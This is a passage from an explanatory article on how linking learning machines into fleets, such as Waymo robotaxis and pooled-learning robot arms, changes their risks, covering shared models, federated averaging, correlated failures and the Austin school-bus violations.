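# How connecting many learning machines changes their risks

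## What it means for learning machines to be connected

A learning machine is a device whose behaviour comes more from training, on examples or by trial and error, than from rules an engineer wrote. Driverless taxis, warehouse robots and some electric car chargers are examples. Companies increasingly run these machines in fleets, which are groups under one operator or maker that usually run the same or closely related software. Machines in a fleet can benefit from each other's experience and receive the same repair overnight. They can also go wrong together or get in each other's way, and an inspector who examines only one machine may not detect these problems.

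Take a fleet of 3,000 driverless taxis. Waymo, the self-driving unit of Google's parent company Alphabet, reports in *Advice, not control* (2026) that its fleet was this size in February 2026 and drove over four million miles a week.

### Inside one taxi

A computer in each taxi runs a model, a mathematical function that turns numbers from cameras and other sensors into other numbers, such as the likely path of a cyclist or an angle for the steering wheel. The function contains a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. Training changes these weights a little at a time to bring the outputs closer to what the engineers want. In a fleet like this one, the weights usually stay fixed after training while the car drives, so a taxi that handles a strange junction badly on Tuesday is no better at it on Wednesday unless somebody changes its weights.

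A policy is the rule a machine uses to choose what to do. It can be written a = π_θ(o), where o is what the sensors report at a given moment, a is the action, π is the policy and θ is the policy's weights. Real driving software is much more complicated than this formula, because it combines several models with hand-written code. If all 3,000 taxis have the same θ, they share a policy, and two taxis with the same o will produce the same a, apart from any randomness in the software. An update replaces θ with new weights, or changes the code, maps or limits around it. An over-the-air update does this remotely.

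The taxi is also a cyber-physical system, meaning that its software senses and acts on the physical world. A smart charger is one too, but a spreadsheet is not.

### Four kinds of link

"Connected" can mean at least four things, and they work at very different speeds.

The simplest link is a shared model, which the operator sends to every car. The operator can also send code and maps this way, and updates can reach the cars quickly. In a Waymo recall over flooded roads, US regulators dated the first incident to 20 April 2026, and all 3,791 affected cars had an interim software update by the end of that day, according to Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* (2026). The update included changes to weather controls and maps, and may not have changed the model's weights. Noticing a fault and fixing it fully takes longer. WPXI's *Waymo recalls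 3,800 robotaxis after glitch caused vehicles to enter flooded roads* (2026) mentions another empty Waymo in high water in San Antonio on 4 April, sixteen days earlier. When Waymo recalled 4,488 cars in November 2026 after eleven entries into closed freeway lanes, it had no final fix to send, so the cars stayed off freeways, according to Hale's *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet* (2026).

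In pooled learning, the cars also send recordings, or changes to their weights, to the operator, who uses them to improve the common model and then sends it back out. El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026) reports that Waymo had logged 271.3 million driverless miles by the end of June 2026 and was adding about 50 million each quarter. It also reports that this mileage lets the company map more streets and train its systems. Sending the data is fast, but retraining and testing are slow, so a lesson from one car probably takes days at best to reach the others, and quite possibly months.

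Machines can also be connected by messages, which carry facts, requests or commands while the machines are at work. These may travel between cars or between a car and an office. Waymo's cars send requests for advice to human helpers, and Particle.news' *Waymo Discloses Overseas Support for U.S. Robotaxis, Says Humans Don’t Drive*, a brief news summary, gives the median one-way delay as about 150 milliseconds from the company's US centres and 250 from those abroad. A car at 40 miles an hour covers roughly 2.7 metres in the shorter time and 4.5 in the longer, and the helper still needs time to look at the scene. Senator Markey's office (2026) asked seven American operators about such delays. The answers varied, and Axios concluded from this in *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) that each company decides for itself how much delay is dangerous.

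The last link is a shared physical environment, which connects machines even without radio. A taxi that stops in a lane blocks the car behind it, whoever built that car. When a charger draws current, it slightly changes the voltage for other devices on the same line. Machines affect each other through this link by taking up space, exerting force, causing delays and drawing electricity. These effects spread at different speeds. A queue of cars grows over seconds and minutes, while a disturbance on a power grid travels far faster. An operator can break this link only by removing machines from the shared environment.

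### Network power and two similar terms

The term "network power" has no settled technical meaning. Here it means the extra capacity for benefit or harm that a set of machines has because they are linked. In the flood recall, it includes the ability to change 3,791 cars within a day, whereas unlinked cars would each need a visit from a mechanic. A faulty update could reach the linked cars just as fast.

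Economists have a different idea with a similar name. A network effect, in their sense, is the growth of a product's value to each user as more people use it, the telephone being the standard case. The familiar formula is Metcalfe's law, after Robert Metcalfe, a co-inventor of the Ethernet networking standard. It makes the value of a network proportional to the square of its number of users, because n users can form n(n − 1)/2 pairs. For 3,000 users that is 4,498,500 pairs, and for 6,000 it is about four times as many. (Metcalfe himself allowed that the value per connection may fall as a network grows.)

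The formula doesn't suit a taxi fleet. If each car communicates mainly with the operator, 3,000 cars make 3,000 links to the centre, rather than 4.5 million links to each other. Value to users is also the wrong measure of risk. The owner of a smart charger gains almost nothing when a neighbour buys the same model, but a single bad update could disable both chargers.

The phrase "network power" comes from David Singh Grewal, a political theorist who used it as the title of a 2008 book. He meant the pull of widely adopted standards, such as a common language or a set of trade rules. As more people adopt a standard, it becomes harder to stay outside it, until people are only formally free to choose whether to join. Makers of robots may well feel that pull when they choose software. But Grewal's idea is about pressure on the people who choose, and it explains little about what the machines can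 do once someone has linked them.

### Emergent failures and the disconnection test

An emergent failure is one that belongs to the set of machines and that no test of one member alone can find. Herbert Simon gave a similar definition of complex systems in 1962, as systems whose many parts interact in such a way that working out the whole from the parts "is not a trivial matter". *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen, 2025) starts from his definition. Simon meant that this is difficult, not impossible. An engineer who tests one taxi among 2,999 simulated ones might find an emergent failure before it happens.

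A disconnection test can identify which kind of link a failure depends on. If cutting one kind of link and leaving the others in place would prevent the failure, the failure depends on that kind.

A flat tyre passes through the test unchanged. Cut any link and the nail is still in the tyre.

A bad update sent to all 3,000 cars is a different case, because the cars are connected by the model they share. The fault would be present even if every car sat in its own garage, with no messages between them and no shared road. Removing this connection means imagining that each car had its own separately developed software, since disconnecting the radios the day after the update would leave the fault in place. In that imagined fleet, the fault would stay in one car. When machines share a model, the same fault can make many of them fail together, which engineers call correlated failure. A careful test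 of one car might catch the fault, but it could not show how many cars would fail in the same hour, because that part of the loss depends on the whole fleet.

Human drivers cause traffic jams without sharing a model, pooling data or talking to each other, so self-driving cars may still cause jams if all three of those links are removed. The jam would disappear if the cars were on separate roads.

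The test can wrongly rule out two links when either one alone could cause the failure. Suppose a malicious program could reach a taxi through an update or through a message from an infected neighbour. Cutting one route leaves the other open, so neither looks necessary, and only cutting both together shows that they matter. Many real failures also vary in degree. A jam of identical taxis may be worse than a jam of assorted ones, for example, and in such cases it is better to ask how much of the failure would remain if the link were cut. Finding that a link contributes to a failure also doesn't mean it should be removed, since a taxi that relies on remote help may be less safe without it.

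### What researchers expect of connected AI

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest recent account. It describes a network as nodes (people, organisations, machines) and the connections between them. It uses "network effects" to mean the consequences of how the individual nodes and connections, the overall pattern of connection and the behaviour of the whole network depend on one another. This third use of the term is wider than the economists' and doesn't assume that the effects are good.

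Networks may change in three ways as AI systems take over roles from people. They may become much larger, because anyone can copy software quickly. Interactions may become much faster, because AI systems transmit information and act faster than people do. Connections may become much denser, because a general-purpose system can deal with many more kinds of partner than a specialised one.

Hammond and colleagues have mostly software agents in mind, and their argument is somewhat weaker for physical machines such as taxis. Copying a model's weights takes moments, but each taxi has to be built. According to unnamed sources whose account Ramirez relays in *Waymo plans to quintuple fleet to 20,000, Semafor reports*, Waymo had 4,000 cars in October 2026 and planned to have 20,000 by the end of 2027. That is rapid growth for a car fleet but very slow for software. The point about speed also applies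 only in part, because a warning may arrive in a fraction of a second but the car still needs several seconds to stop. Density is the most doubtful of the three, because a taxi or a charger has one job and works with few other machines. However, it shares a road or a power line with many other things, and its designers did not choose most of those connections.

Their more important claim is that a system can work as intended locally while contributing to serious harm globally. They illustrated this with a small experiment. The language model GPT-4 wrote ten factual questions about each of 100 news articles. An older model, GPT-3.5, then rewrote each article repeatedly in different styles, and after every rewrite they tested how well it could still answer the questions from the text. Correct answers fell from about 96% at the start to under 60% by the eighth rewrite. If the loss were even,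 that would be about 6% of the remaining accuracy per step, which an evaluator looking at a single rewrite might well accept. These are old models passing along texts, so the figures don't apply to taxis, but there too an error that is tolerable at one step can become intolerable along a chain.

Manheim (2018), in *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, had already asked how such failures arise, starting from a narrower place. His agents each pursue a measurable target that stands in imperfectly for what their designers want. A multi-agent failure occurs when an agent that can do well in some circumstances harms its own results because of what other agents do. Malice is optional. Manheim lists five ways for this to happen:

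- in accidental steering, several agents together push a system into a state that at least one of them did not anticipate;
- in coordination failure, agents clash although their goals could be compatible;
- in adversarial optimisation, an opponent exploits gaps in a victim's model of the world;
- in input spoofing and filtering, an opponent feeds the victim false evidence or hides true evidence;
- in goal co-option, an opponent takes control of the computer system that the victim runs on or relies on.

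Accidental steering matters most for a fleet without enemies, and one of Manheim's toy models shows how it happens. Each agent i raises its own quantity xᵢ without seeing the others'. As long as the total Σxᵢ is at or below a threshold T, each agent's payoff is a + Σxᵢ, where a is a constant, so a higher total is better. Above T, the payoff becomes a − Σxᵢ.

For example, let xᵢ be 1 when taxi i takes a short cut down a side street that has room for 100 cars. The payoff is a + 1 if one taxi takes it and a + 100 if a hundred do, but the hundred-and-first brings it down to a − 101. Engineers who test a single taxi will always find the short cut harmless, however often they repeat the test. In Manheim's real example, just two simple pricing programs on Amazon reacted to each other until an ordinary biology book cost tens of millions of dollars.

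Manheim's account does not fully apply to fleets, for two reasons. He counts only damage to an agent's own results, so a fleet that met all its targets while holding up an ambulance would fall outside his definition. His agents also act without coordination, whereas one company runs all 3,000 taxis and could, in principle, design its system to count the cars in the side street. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, a comment on a power cut in San Francisco, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith noted that robotaxis were blocking other robotaxis. He suggested that such gridlock may be hard to clear if the operator treats each car as independent rather than as part of a larger system.

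Both accounts are mainly classifications with examples. They give good reasons to look for failures of the fleet as a whole, but they don't estimate how often such failures will happen.

### What physical action adds

Kolt and colleagues argue that AI systems with few connections to other systems probably pose less severe risks. For machines that move or control things, such as taxis but not chatbots, the severity also depends on what happens in the minutes after something goes wrong.

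Some of the harm is irreversible. An operator can restore earlier software from a backup, but a software update can't undo an injury or a death. On 20 April 2026, floodwater in San Antonio swept an empty Waymo into Salado Creek, and WPXI reports that crews needed four days to recover it. A passenger in the car could have been hurt or killed.

Stopping can also be dangerous, because a halted taxi is an obstacle and many at once can close a street, whereas a halted computer program usually does little further damage. On 20 December 2025 a fire at an electrical substation cut power to roughly 30% of San Francisco and put traffic lights out. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, says that over 1,500 Waymo robotaxis stalled at dark junctions or in traffic lanes. That number may count stalls rather than cars, because Herger's *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat* (2026), relaying a Bloomberg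 estimate, puts the company's San Francisco fleet at only a little over 1,200 nine months later. People had to retrieve cars by hand in at least 63 instances. At least three cars got in the way of emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them the substation fire. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) pointed to a worse case, in which hundreds of robotaxis freeze during an earthquake, a flood or a wildfire.

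When an automated car cannot continue, it should end up in a state that engineers call a minimal risk condition. Smith wants the industry standard to set minimum requirements for this state. He thinks a car that merely pauses in a live traffic lane, where a human driver would not, has not reached a minimal risk condition.

The third difference is the shortage of people who can step in. Waymo had about 70 remote helpers on duty worldwide for its 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43. Most can only advise. The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reports that only a US-based response team could move a stopped vehicle. Seventy helpers may be enough on an ordinary day, but if a tenth of the fleet needed advice in the same minute, 230 of those 300 cars would have to wait, some of them blocking traffic.

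Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a human for confirmation first. During the Saturday blackout, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals, so a test of one car at one dark light would very likely have gone well. But requests from across the city arrived in a spike that created a backlog, and the late answers added to the congestion.

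By the disconnection test, all three connections mattered, since weakening any one of them would probably have reduced the disruption. The common model made every car request confirmation in the same way, the message link sent all the requests to the same small staff, and the shared road meant that each delayed car held up the traffic behind it. Waymo began with the common model, sending the whole fleet an update with information about power cuts so that the cars could cross dark junctions with less hesitation.

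## What a fleet can learn that one machine cannot

After the San Francisco power cut, Waymo changed the software in all its cars, including those that had not been near a junction with failed traffic lights. Pooled learning is meant to spread lessons this way routinely. A machine that learns alone has only its own history to draw on, which is short and may be unlike any other machine's.

### The pooled-learning loop

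The loop begins with each machine recording its sensor readings and actions as it works. A recording alone doesn't show whether an action was good, so a person or a measuring device has to label the outcome, for example as "parcel dropped". The operator then uses the labeled recordings from all the machines to update their shared model and sends the new version to every machine, and the loop starts again.

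Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Task Interactive Robot Fleet Learning with Visual World Models*, trained robot arms on household tasks over three rounds, in simulation and on real hardware. The robots first learned to imitate human demonstrations. While they worked, a second model predicted what their cameras would show next. If the prediction resembled an earlier failure, or nothing in the earlier data, the system alerted a person, who could take control. The system added the person's actions to the shared training data and labeled the moments just before each takeover as failures. People had to watch everything in the first round, because there were no earlier takeovers to train the failure predictor on.

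Labels are often the scarce ingredient. A taxi can record all day without anybody noticing that it did something wrong at ten past eight.

### Federated averaging

An operator can collect the machines' recordings and train the model in one place. In federated learning, each machine instead trains its own copy and sends back only the changes to the model's weights. McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google introduced the term in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016). They were thinking of mobile phones, whose data may be too private or too large to upload.

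Their method, federated averaging, works in rounds. The centre sends the current weights to a group of machines, each machine trains on its own examples for a while, and the centre averages the results:

θₜ₊₁ = Σₖ (nₖ / n) θₜ₊₁ᵏ

Here t is the round number, and k runs over the K machines that take part. After its local training, machine k has weights θₜ₊₁ᵏ (the k is a label, not a power). Machine k holds nₖ examples, and all K machines together hold n. The new common set of weights is θₜ₊₁. Because the fractions nₖ/n add up to 1, the centre gets the same result by adding the weighted average of the changes, Δₖ = θₜ₊₁ᵏ − θₜ, to the old weights θₜ.

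Suppose one weight is 0.50. Car A has 300 examples and moves it up by 0.10, while car B has 100 examples and moves it down by 0.04. Averaging these changes in proportion to each car's number of examples gives a new value of 0.50 + 0.75 × 0.10 − 0.25 × 0.04 = 0.565. Both cars receive this higher value, although B's own data lowered the weight.

If each machine took a single training step using all its examples, averaging the results would give exactly the step that a central computer would have taken with all the data. When the machines take many local steps before averaging, their copies diverge and the match is only approximate, but they communicate far less. McMahan and colleagues tested five model designs on four datasets and needed 10 to 100 times fewer rounds of communication than a method that synchronises after every step. Plain averaging does not distinguish useful changes from poisoned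 ones, which an attacker can exploit.

### Rare events

The simplest case for pooling is arithmetic. Suppose an event happens once per million kilometres. A car that drives 50,000 km a year meets it about once in 20 years, probably longer than the car will last. A fleet of 3,000 such cars covers 150 million km a year and meets it about 150 times, or once every two and a half days. (Judging by its weekly mileage, Waymo's fleet drives more than twice as far per car.)

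A single car would need 2,000 years to encounter an event a hundred times rarer, while the fleet would encounter it three times every two years. That is still very little to learn from, so a large fleet can learn about much rarer events than one car can, but some events are too rare even for the fleet.

The 150 encounters may also provide less information than 150 independent ones would. If they all happen at one awkward junction, they mostly teach the model about that junction. Statisticians estimate the equivalent number of independent examples with the formula m / (1 + (m − 1)r), where m is the number of examples and r is the correlation between any two of them. With m = 150 and r = 0.1, the 150 encounters are only as informative as about nine independent ones for estimating an average.

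### The 96-robot study

Yu, Yu, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested part of this argument directly on robots. In *Learning from Fleet Experience*, they trained up to 96 two-armed robots on five tabletop tasks. The researchers came from Tsinghua University, the computing company Infinigence AI and AgiBot, which makes the robots.

Training for each task began with human demonstrations, which produced a first policy. Operators then watched robots use it and took over when something went wrong. The demonstrations gave an average success rate of 36.3% across the five tasks, and the takeovers raised it to 81.0%.

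From then on, nobody showed the robots what to do. A robot attempted the task, and an operator marked the attempt as a success or a failure. Successes from all the robots went into a common store. For each failure, the software took up to three seconds of recording from shortly before the end and searched the store for the ten successful attempts containing the most similar stretch, judged by camera images and joint positions. Training then used those stretches more often, but never used the failed actions as examples. If one robot dropped a lid, for instance, the policy could train more on a recording of another robot placing a lid correctly.

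The probability of drawing stretch i for training is P(i) = wᵢ / Σⱼ wⱼ, where wᵢ is the priority of stretch i. Each new search first multiplies the old priorities by 0.88, so old failures gradually lose influence, and then raises the priority of the stretch it lands on. The robots sent whole recordings to the centre, so this is pooled learning but not federated learning.

Yu and colleagues tested each policy in 120 trials, 60 on each of two robots that had contributed no training data. The smallest and largest fleets gave these success rates:

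| Task | Starting policy | Smallest fleet tried | Largest fleet tried |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flower arrangement | 98.3% | 96.7% (4 robots) | 99.2% (16 robots) |
| Clothes folding | 85.8% | 83.3% (4 robots) | 98.3% (16 robots) |
| Phone charging | 60.0% | 40.0% (2 robots) | 97.5% (16 robots) |
| Stool assembly | 81.7% | 75.0% (8 robots) | 93.3% (32 robots) |
| Phone packaging | 79.2% | 50.8% (4 robots) | 98.3% (96 robots) |

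On phone packaging, where the robot puts five items into a box and closes it, the largest fleets raised successes from 95 in 120 trials (79%) to 118 (98%). Six people steering the robots remotely succeeded 75% of the time on the same task. On flower arrangement, the largest fleets gained only one success in 120 trials.

More surprisingly, the middle column shows that on every task, the smallest fleet ended up performing worse than the policy it started from. The drops on flowers and clothes were two and three trials and may be due to chance, but those on phone charging and phone packaging were far too large for chance to explain. Yu and colleagues suggest that a small fleet's successes may be too few and too similar to cover the ways the policy fails.

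Training on corrections from a single robot could do even more damage. In the earlier stage with human takeovers, this cut success at stool assembly from 63.3% to 1.7%. The tests used two other robots, so the policy may still have worked well enough at the bench where it learned. The researchers think it may have adapted too closely to one robot's surroundings and one operator's habits.

The most complete data on fleet size come from phone packaging, where the success rate was 50.8% with 4 robots, 70.8% with 8, 86.7% with 16, 92.5% with 32, 95.0% with 64 and 98.3% with 96. Each robot collected data for the same length of time, so larger fleets also collected more data. This means the experiment cannot separate the benefit of having many different robots from the benefit of having many attempts. Separating them would require comparing 96 robots with 8 that ran twelve times as long. Each figure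 also comes from one trained policy, and with 120 trials the difference between 64 and 96 robots could be due to chance.

Pooling alone was not enough either. When Yu and colleagues switched off the search and let 16 robots learn from random successes in the store, performance on phone packaging fell from 79.2% to 64.2%.

People still judged every attempt and reset every table. In the 96-robot run, the fleet finished 9,834 attempts in just under seven hours, excluding the lunch break, or about 24 a minute. The work of judging and resetting grows with the number of robots. A fleet that could judge its own results would avoid much of this work, but if one robot wrongly recorded that it had closed the box, the others would learn the same mistake.

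*Learning while Deploying* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a second fleet system, which kept more of the human help. It ran 16 two-armed robots on eight tasks, including restocking groceries, and people could intervene throughout. The system uses reinforcement learning, in which software estimates how much future success an action is likely to bring and shifts the policy towards actions with high estimates. It produced one policy for all eight tasks, whereas Yu and colleagues trained one per task. The average success rate reached 95%, with the largest gains on long tasks. The tasks differ between the two studies, so their success rates are weak evidence about which method is better. AgiBot took part in both projects, and a test by an unconnected group, with robots in real workplaces, would be more informative than another high score.

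### Do connected copies learn more than people?

Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern neural networks, thinks that the ability to pool gives digital machines a deep advantage over brains. His argument, set out by Hinton, in *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, runs roughly as follows:

1. Digital software is separate from its hardware, so exactly the same model can run on many computers.
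2. Thousands of identical copies can each study different data.
3. Since the copies are identical, they can share what they learn by averaging their weight changes.
4. A brain's knowledge is tied to that particular brain, so people have to pass it on by teaching and imitation, which is slow.
5. A set of copies can therefore learn thousands of times more than any one person.

The first three premises describe federated averaging quite well, although "identical" is a strong condition. Two generations of taxis can't average their weights if their models are built differently, and a taxi whose weights stay fixed on the road has no changes to share. The fourth premise seems right as a contrast, but people also have books, schools and driving instructors. The premises most securely support a claim about how much a model can absorb in total, which is separate from how much it takes from each experience.

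*Doctors and drivers will lose jobs*, a newspaper column by Cruz, relays an argument about coordination from the historian Yuval Noah Harari's book *21 Lessons for the 21st Century*. Harari argues that human drivers are individuals, who are hard to connect and keep up to date. Computers can form a single network, in which two cars approaching a junction are parts of one algorithm and are less likely to misread each other. When a traffic rule changes, every car can receive the new rule at once. Harari concludes that it is a mistake to compare one self-driving car with one human driver, and that the comparison should use the integrated network instead.

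This describes one company's fleet better than a city's traffic, where cars from several makers share the junction with people. Harari also warns that an error in a single medical system might kill every patient in the world, whereas one doctor's error doesn't. He proposes running many different algorithms on the same network so that a patient can get a second opinion. That could work for a patient with an afternoon to compare diagnoses, but a car has perhaps a second. Cars running a hundred different algorithms would also lose some of the original advantage, because they would no longer be parts of one algorithm at the junction.

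Ferenc Huszár, a machine-learning researcher, has objected that such a system may learn far less from each interaction than a person does. Suppose a model needs 10,000 encounters to learn what a person learns from one. If 3,000 cars each meet the event once, the fleet has still learned less than one driver who met it once. The fleet learns more than the driver only if it has enough encounters to make up for learning less from each.

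The 96-robot run fits this worry. The robots needed 9,834 attempts to remove most of the remaining failures in packing a phone, and a person would probably need only a few. The comparison is a little unfair because an adult has had decades of practice with boxes, though the robots' policy had also been trained beforehand. Huszár's point doesn't affect the fleet's advantage in sharing what it learns. Each new robot starts with what the fleet has already learned, while a child has to start again. But inefficiency matters a great deal for rare dangers, because the fleet has few encounters to learn from.

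### School buses in Austin

Robotaxi companies often promise that the whole fleet will learn from any one car's mistake. *Austin's school-bus incidents have become a test of autonomous learning claims*, a Developments Today rewrite of a Wired report, compares that promise with what happened in Austin, Texas. For months, Waymo's cars there drove past school buses that had stopped with red lights flashing and stop arms out, which Texas law forbids because children may be crossing.

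Waymo gave its chronology to NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (10 December 2025). The cars already had features meant to keep them out of the way of priority vehicles, including buses. A software release of 20 August, which reached the fleet broadly in mid-September, changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. After the change, a car waiting for a school bus could calculate that it was in the bus's way and drive on. The mistake reached 3,067 vehicles through the same link that was meant to spread lessons.

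The first known case came on 22 September, when a Waymo car slowed to 5 mph and then drove past a school bus's extended stop arm. Engineers found the cause in October. On 30 October a Waymo committee decided to release a fix ahead of the normal schedule, and the cars received it in stages between 5 and 17 November. The last car was fixed 56 days after the first known mistake, and delivery took 12 of those days. Waymo knew of 12 related citations and no collisions. When it decided on a formal recall on 2 December, every car already had the new software.

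The violations continued. Austin's school district counted 19 since the start of the school year, an average of 1.5 a week, according to its letter in NHTSA's file. Five happened after Waymo wrote on 5 November that updates were in place. The cars in some of those cases may still have had the old software, because the rollout took another twelve days.

No such excuse applies to the later cases. In December the district lent Waymo a car park and seven buses of different makes for a four-hour test with two Waymo cars. A district official said in School Transportation News' *Waymo driverless vehicles continue to illegally pass school buses* that two or three more violations followed. The Independent's *Waymo cars breaking law in Austin despite software update, new video shows* describes one on 19 December, in which a car appeared to slow without fully stopping while an adult and a child crossed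 in front of it. FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* reports four violations between 11 December and 12 January, and 24 in total.

The case on 12 January shows that a lesson can reach a car and still not be enough to prevent a violation. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the federal accident investigators, the empty car was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. It then sent a remote helper in Michigan a question about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The helper answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles passed the same bus. The investigators have not yet determined the cause, but this sequence looks different from the fault in the recall, because the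 car stopped correctly and drove past only after a wrong human answer. If an operator used such an answer as a training label, the whole fleet would learn the wrong thing.

Waymo said its performance had improved materially since the update, but the Austin figures don't show whether it had. The NTSB account adds a violation on 14 January, bringing the total to five in the 35 days after the recall report, or one a week. That is lower than 1.5 a week, but the period included the winter holidays, when few school buses run.

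In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the fix had been adequate, covering 2,895 vehicles, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Most of the incidents NHTSA had identified came after Waymo said the repair was complete. That could be true even if the weekly rate had dropped sharply, because the faulty release was in wide use for only about nine weeks before the repair was complete, and almost a year passed between then and the inquiry. Bot Mutiny's blog post *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) reports that NHTSA has not made the total public, and that Waymo says it has received no citations since March.

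FOX 7 Austin reports that a district police official compared Waymo's cars with human drivers, saying that about 98% of those cited for passing a bus are not cited again. But one person meets few school buses, while Waymo's cars are on the road all day, so violations per bus encountered would be a fairer measure. If the network is the proper unit, as Harari holds, then it has one driving record, with at least 24 entries in Austin.

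On this evidence, connecting cars helps much more with distributing fixes than with learning them. Once Waymo had a fix, it could install it in every car within two weeks, faster than any driving school could retrain as many drivers. But engineers had to find the cause and write the fix, and correcting one cause did not teach the cars to recognize in general when to wait for a school bus.

### When pooling hurts a member

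Austin's buses may also have been unlike those in most of the data. Waymo said it had been recording their light patterns under various conditions, which suggests that local equipment might have been part of the difficulty, though nobody has established this. More generally, the averaging formula counts every example equally, so a machine in unusual conditions has little influence on the model it must use.

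Suppose 2,900 taxis work in a dry city and 100 in a snowy one, and each taxi supplies the same amount of data. At a certain speed, the best gap to the car in front is 2 seconds in the dry city and 6 in the snowy one. If the shared model can learn only one number and training minimises the average squared error, it will learn (2,900 × 2 + 100 × 6) / 3,000, or about 2.1 seconds. That is nearly right for the dry city, but the taxis in the snow will follow at about a third of the distance they need. Adding more dry-city taxis would shorten that distance slightly further.

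A real model can learn more than one number. If its sensors detect snow, it can learn one gap for dry roads and another for snow, and experience from both cities may then help both. The harm remains when the sensors miss the relevant difference, or when unusual cases are so few that training barely adjusts the model to them. McMahan and colleagues report that federated averaging is robust when machines have different kinds of data, but a shared model can train well overall and still work poorly for a particular machine.

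Even robots of the same make, doing the same task at the same site, had very different results in the 96-robot run. Robots 3 and 4 succeeded in most of their attempts, while robots 6 and 7 failed in most of theirs, a difference that a fleet average would have hidden. Yu and colleagues don't give the reason, which could lie in the hardware or the set-up as easily as in the shared policy.

Whether a member should leave the pool depends on which is larger, the gap between the common answer and its own best answer, or the error from learning only from its own few examples. The second error shrinks as the member's own data grow. The snowy city's 100 taxis would probably do better with their own rule for following distance, because they follow other cars all day. They would do worse on the once-in-a-million-kilometres event, because between them they would meet it only about five times a year.

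## Why machines with the same model fail together

Even a new taxi in the pool gets the shared model's faults along with what the model has learned. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when several machines fail because of one underlying fault or event. The cause may be inside the machines, such as a software error, or outside them, such as a power cut that they all respond to in the same way.

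Engineers worry about common causes of failure because they can disable a system and its backup together. Suppose an aircraft has two pumps, either of which is enough, and each fails on one flight in a thousand. If they fail independently, both fail on one flight in a million. But if a tenth of each pump's failures come from something that stops both, such as contaminated fuel, both fail on about one flight in ten thousand.

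### How correlation changes the number of failures

Let N be the number of cars in a fleet, p the probability that a given car stops in a given hour, and X the number that stop in that hour. On average Np cars stop, however closely their failures go together. The variance of X, which is its average squared distance from that mean, does depend on how they go together:

Var(X) = Np(1 − p)[1 + (N − 1)ρ]

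The correlation between the failures of any two cars is ρ (rho). It is 0 if one car's failure doesn't change the chance that the other fails, and 1 if neither ever fails without the other. The formula assumes that p is the same for every car and ρ is the same for every pair.

If each of N cars fails with probability p, and the failures of any two cars have correlation ρ, the variance in the number of failures has two parts. The cars contribute p(1 − p) each, which gives Np(1 − p), the whole variance if they fail independently. Correlation adds ρp(1 − p) for each of the N(N − 1) ordered pairs of different cars. The number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the fleet size, so even a small positive ρ greatly increases the variance when N is large.

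The results below are for 3,000 cars that each stop with probability 0.001 per hour. The standard deviation, the square root of the variance, gives a typical distance from the mean.

| Correlation ρ | Mean stopped per hour | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 3 | about 1.7 |
| 0.01 | 3 | about 9.6 |
| 1 (all together) | 3 | about 95 |

A correlation of only 0.01 multiplies the variance by 31. If one car has stopped, the chance that any given other car has stopped is about 1.1%, compared with 0.1% if the cars were independent. On average, roughly 33 of the other 2,999 cars will therefore have stopped too.

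The standard deviation doesn't fully describe the danger either. Suppose one software release in ten has a fault that stops each car in 1% of its hours, and the other nine are perfect. Over many releases, p is 0.001 and ρ is about 0.009. While a faulty release is in use, about 30 cars stop every hour. A second fleet, whose cars usually stop independently but all halt together about once in 100,000 hours, or eleven years, can have the same p and a ρ of about 0.01. A city could probably cope with 30 stopped cars an hour, but 3,000 at once would be much harder to handle. The two fleets have almost the same mean and standard deviation but very different tail risk, the risk of rare, very large losses.

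### What an average safety rate leaves out

Companies and regulators usually express safety as a rate per mile or per vehicle-hour. All three fleets in the table have the same rate, one stop per 1,000 car-hours. In the independent fleet, a few cars stop in most hours. In the fleet whose cars all fail together, all 3,000 cars stop at once, about every six weeks on average. That fleet has a 49% chance of having no stops in a 30-day month, and an inspector who looked only at such a month would think it the safest of the three.

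The average rate is a reasonable guide for a passenger deciding whether to get in, because the chance of being in a stopped car is the same in each fleet. It is a poor guide for an ambulance service or a towing company, which has to deal with all the stopped cars in the same hour.

Averages can also improve while a particular shared fault remains. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) reports that California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) had banned the cars from freeways as an "imminent hazard", while the newspaper's own analysis of federal data found that Waymo's crash rate per million miles was falling. The crash rate could fall while the hazard remained because the hazard arose mainly at closed construction zones, which make up a tiny part of the miles, and the incidents that led to the ban had caused no collisions.

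### A fault in every car, triggered in few

Waymo's recalls of May and June 2026 involved a fault that the whole fleet shared but that affected the driving of only a few cars. For the flood recall, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) records Waymo's estimate that all 3,791 vehicles had the defect. On faster roads, a car that detected possibly impassable water might slow down without stopping. The report's chronology lists one event, in which a car drove into floodwater on 20 April.

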